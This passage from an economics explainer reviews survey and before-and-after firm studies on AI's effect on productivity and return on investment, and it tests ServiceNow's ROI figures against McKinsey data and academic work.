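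In this survey, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, and executives expected another 1.4% over the next three years.

The average is a little rough because executives chose from five ranges, and the researchers counted every gain above 5% as 7.5%. If one firm in a hundred had doubled its productivity, the average would have been about 0.9 percentage points higher. The sample also included many small firms, which may have less to gain from AI than the organisations in ServiceNow's survey. But even if firms that used AI accounted for the whole gain, their average gain would be only about 0.4%.

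Other results are mixed. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found productivity gains that varied by industry. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares large American companies and finds that those with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. It suggests, among other explanations, that gains may take time to appear and that, outside the technology sector, AI may appeal more to firms with less productive workers. If the second is true, a simple comparison would understate AI's usefulness.

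In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on productivity growth across the American economy appeared small so far. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, and AI has improved since then, so later effects could be larger.

Firms that spend little on AI can earn a high ROI on it without becoming much more productive. A company with revenue of $100m that spends $200,000 on AI and earns a 160% return gains $320,000, or about 0.3% of revenue. Its managers might be delighted with the project and still report no noticeable change in productivity.

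But this explanation is weaker if AI takes as much of the IT budget as ServiceNow reports. If the same company spent 4% of revenue on IT and 15.8% of that on AI, its AI budget would be $632,000, and a 160% ROI would bring a gain of about $1m. That is about 10% of an operating profit of $10m, twice McKinsey's threshold for high performers. If a fifth of organisations did this well, McKinsey should probably have found more than 6% above its threshold. IT budgets and profit margins vary a lot, and the two surveys asked different people, but the mismatch is a reason to doubt that a 160% ROI is as common among large AI spenders as ServiceNow's figures suggest.

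### Studies that follow firms over time

Economists can better estimate AI's effect by comparing firms before and after they adopt it with similar firms that don't. If an adopter's output per worker rises from $100,000 to $110,000, while that of a similar firm without AI rises from $100,000 to $107,000, the estimated effect of AI is $3,000 rather than $10,000. This estimate is valid only if output per worker would have grown at the same rate in both firms without AI.

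Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, made this kind of comparison with data on Irish firms from 2013 to 2024. On average, the gains were small, took time to appear and did not last. They were larger, quicker and longer-lasting for firms that used AI in marketing, business administration and IT security, and for those with technology that automated workflows or helped with decisions.

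That is some of the best evidence for ServiceNow's claim that automating workflows pays, because the researchers compared adopters with similar firms rather than relying on a maturity score. However, their example of workflow automation is robotic process automation, which uses fixed rules for repetitive work such as copying data between programs. Their data also ends in 2024, before agents were common.

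Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, compared firms before and after they installed AI products and found that adopters later filed more patents than non-adopters. The new patents also received more citations. These patents may eventually raise returns, but a patent costs money long before it earns any, so ROI measured in the first year or two would miss most of the benefit.

The most favourable result comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study of more than 12,000 European and American firms published by the Bank for International Settlements. It estimates that AI raises output per worker by 4%, with no fall in employment. To separate the effect of AI from that of good management, the researchers matched European firms with similar American ones and used the Americans' adoption rates to predict the Europeans'. A European firm's management can't change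 how many of its American peers use AI, so it should not distort the result. The estimate can still be wrong if something else, such as a worldwide boom in an industry, raises both AI use in America and productivity in Europe.

Medium and large firms saw most of the gain, and investment in software, data and staff training added to it. This fits ServiceNow's view that AI works better with good foundations, but doesn't show that those foundations need to be on one platform. The gain also came from firms investing more capital per worker, so it is not a return on investment. If a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year, a 4% gain is worth $400,000 a year before costs. Whether that is a good return depends on what the company spent to get it.
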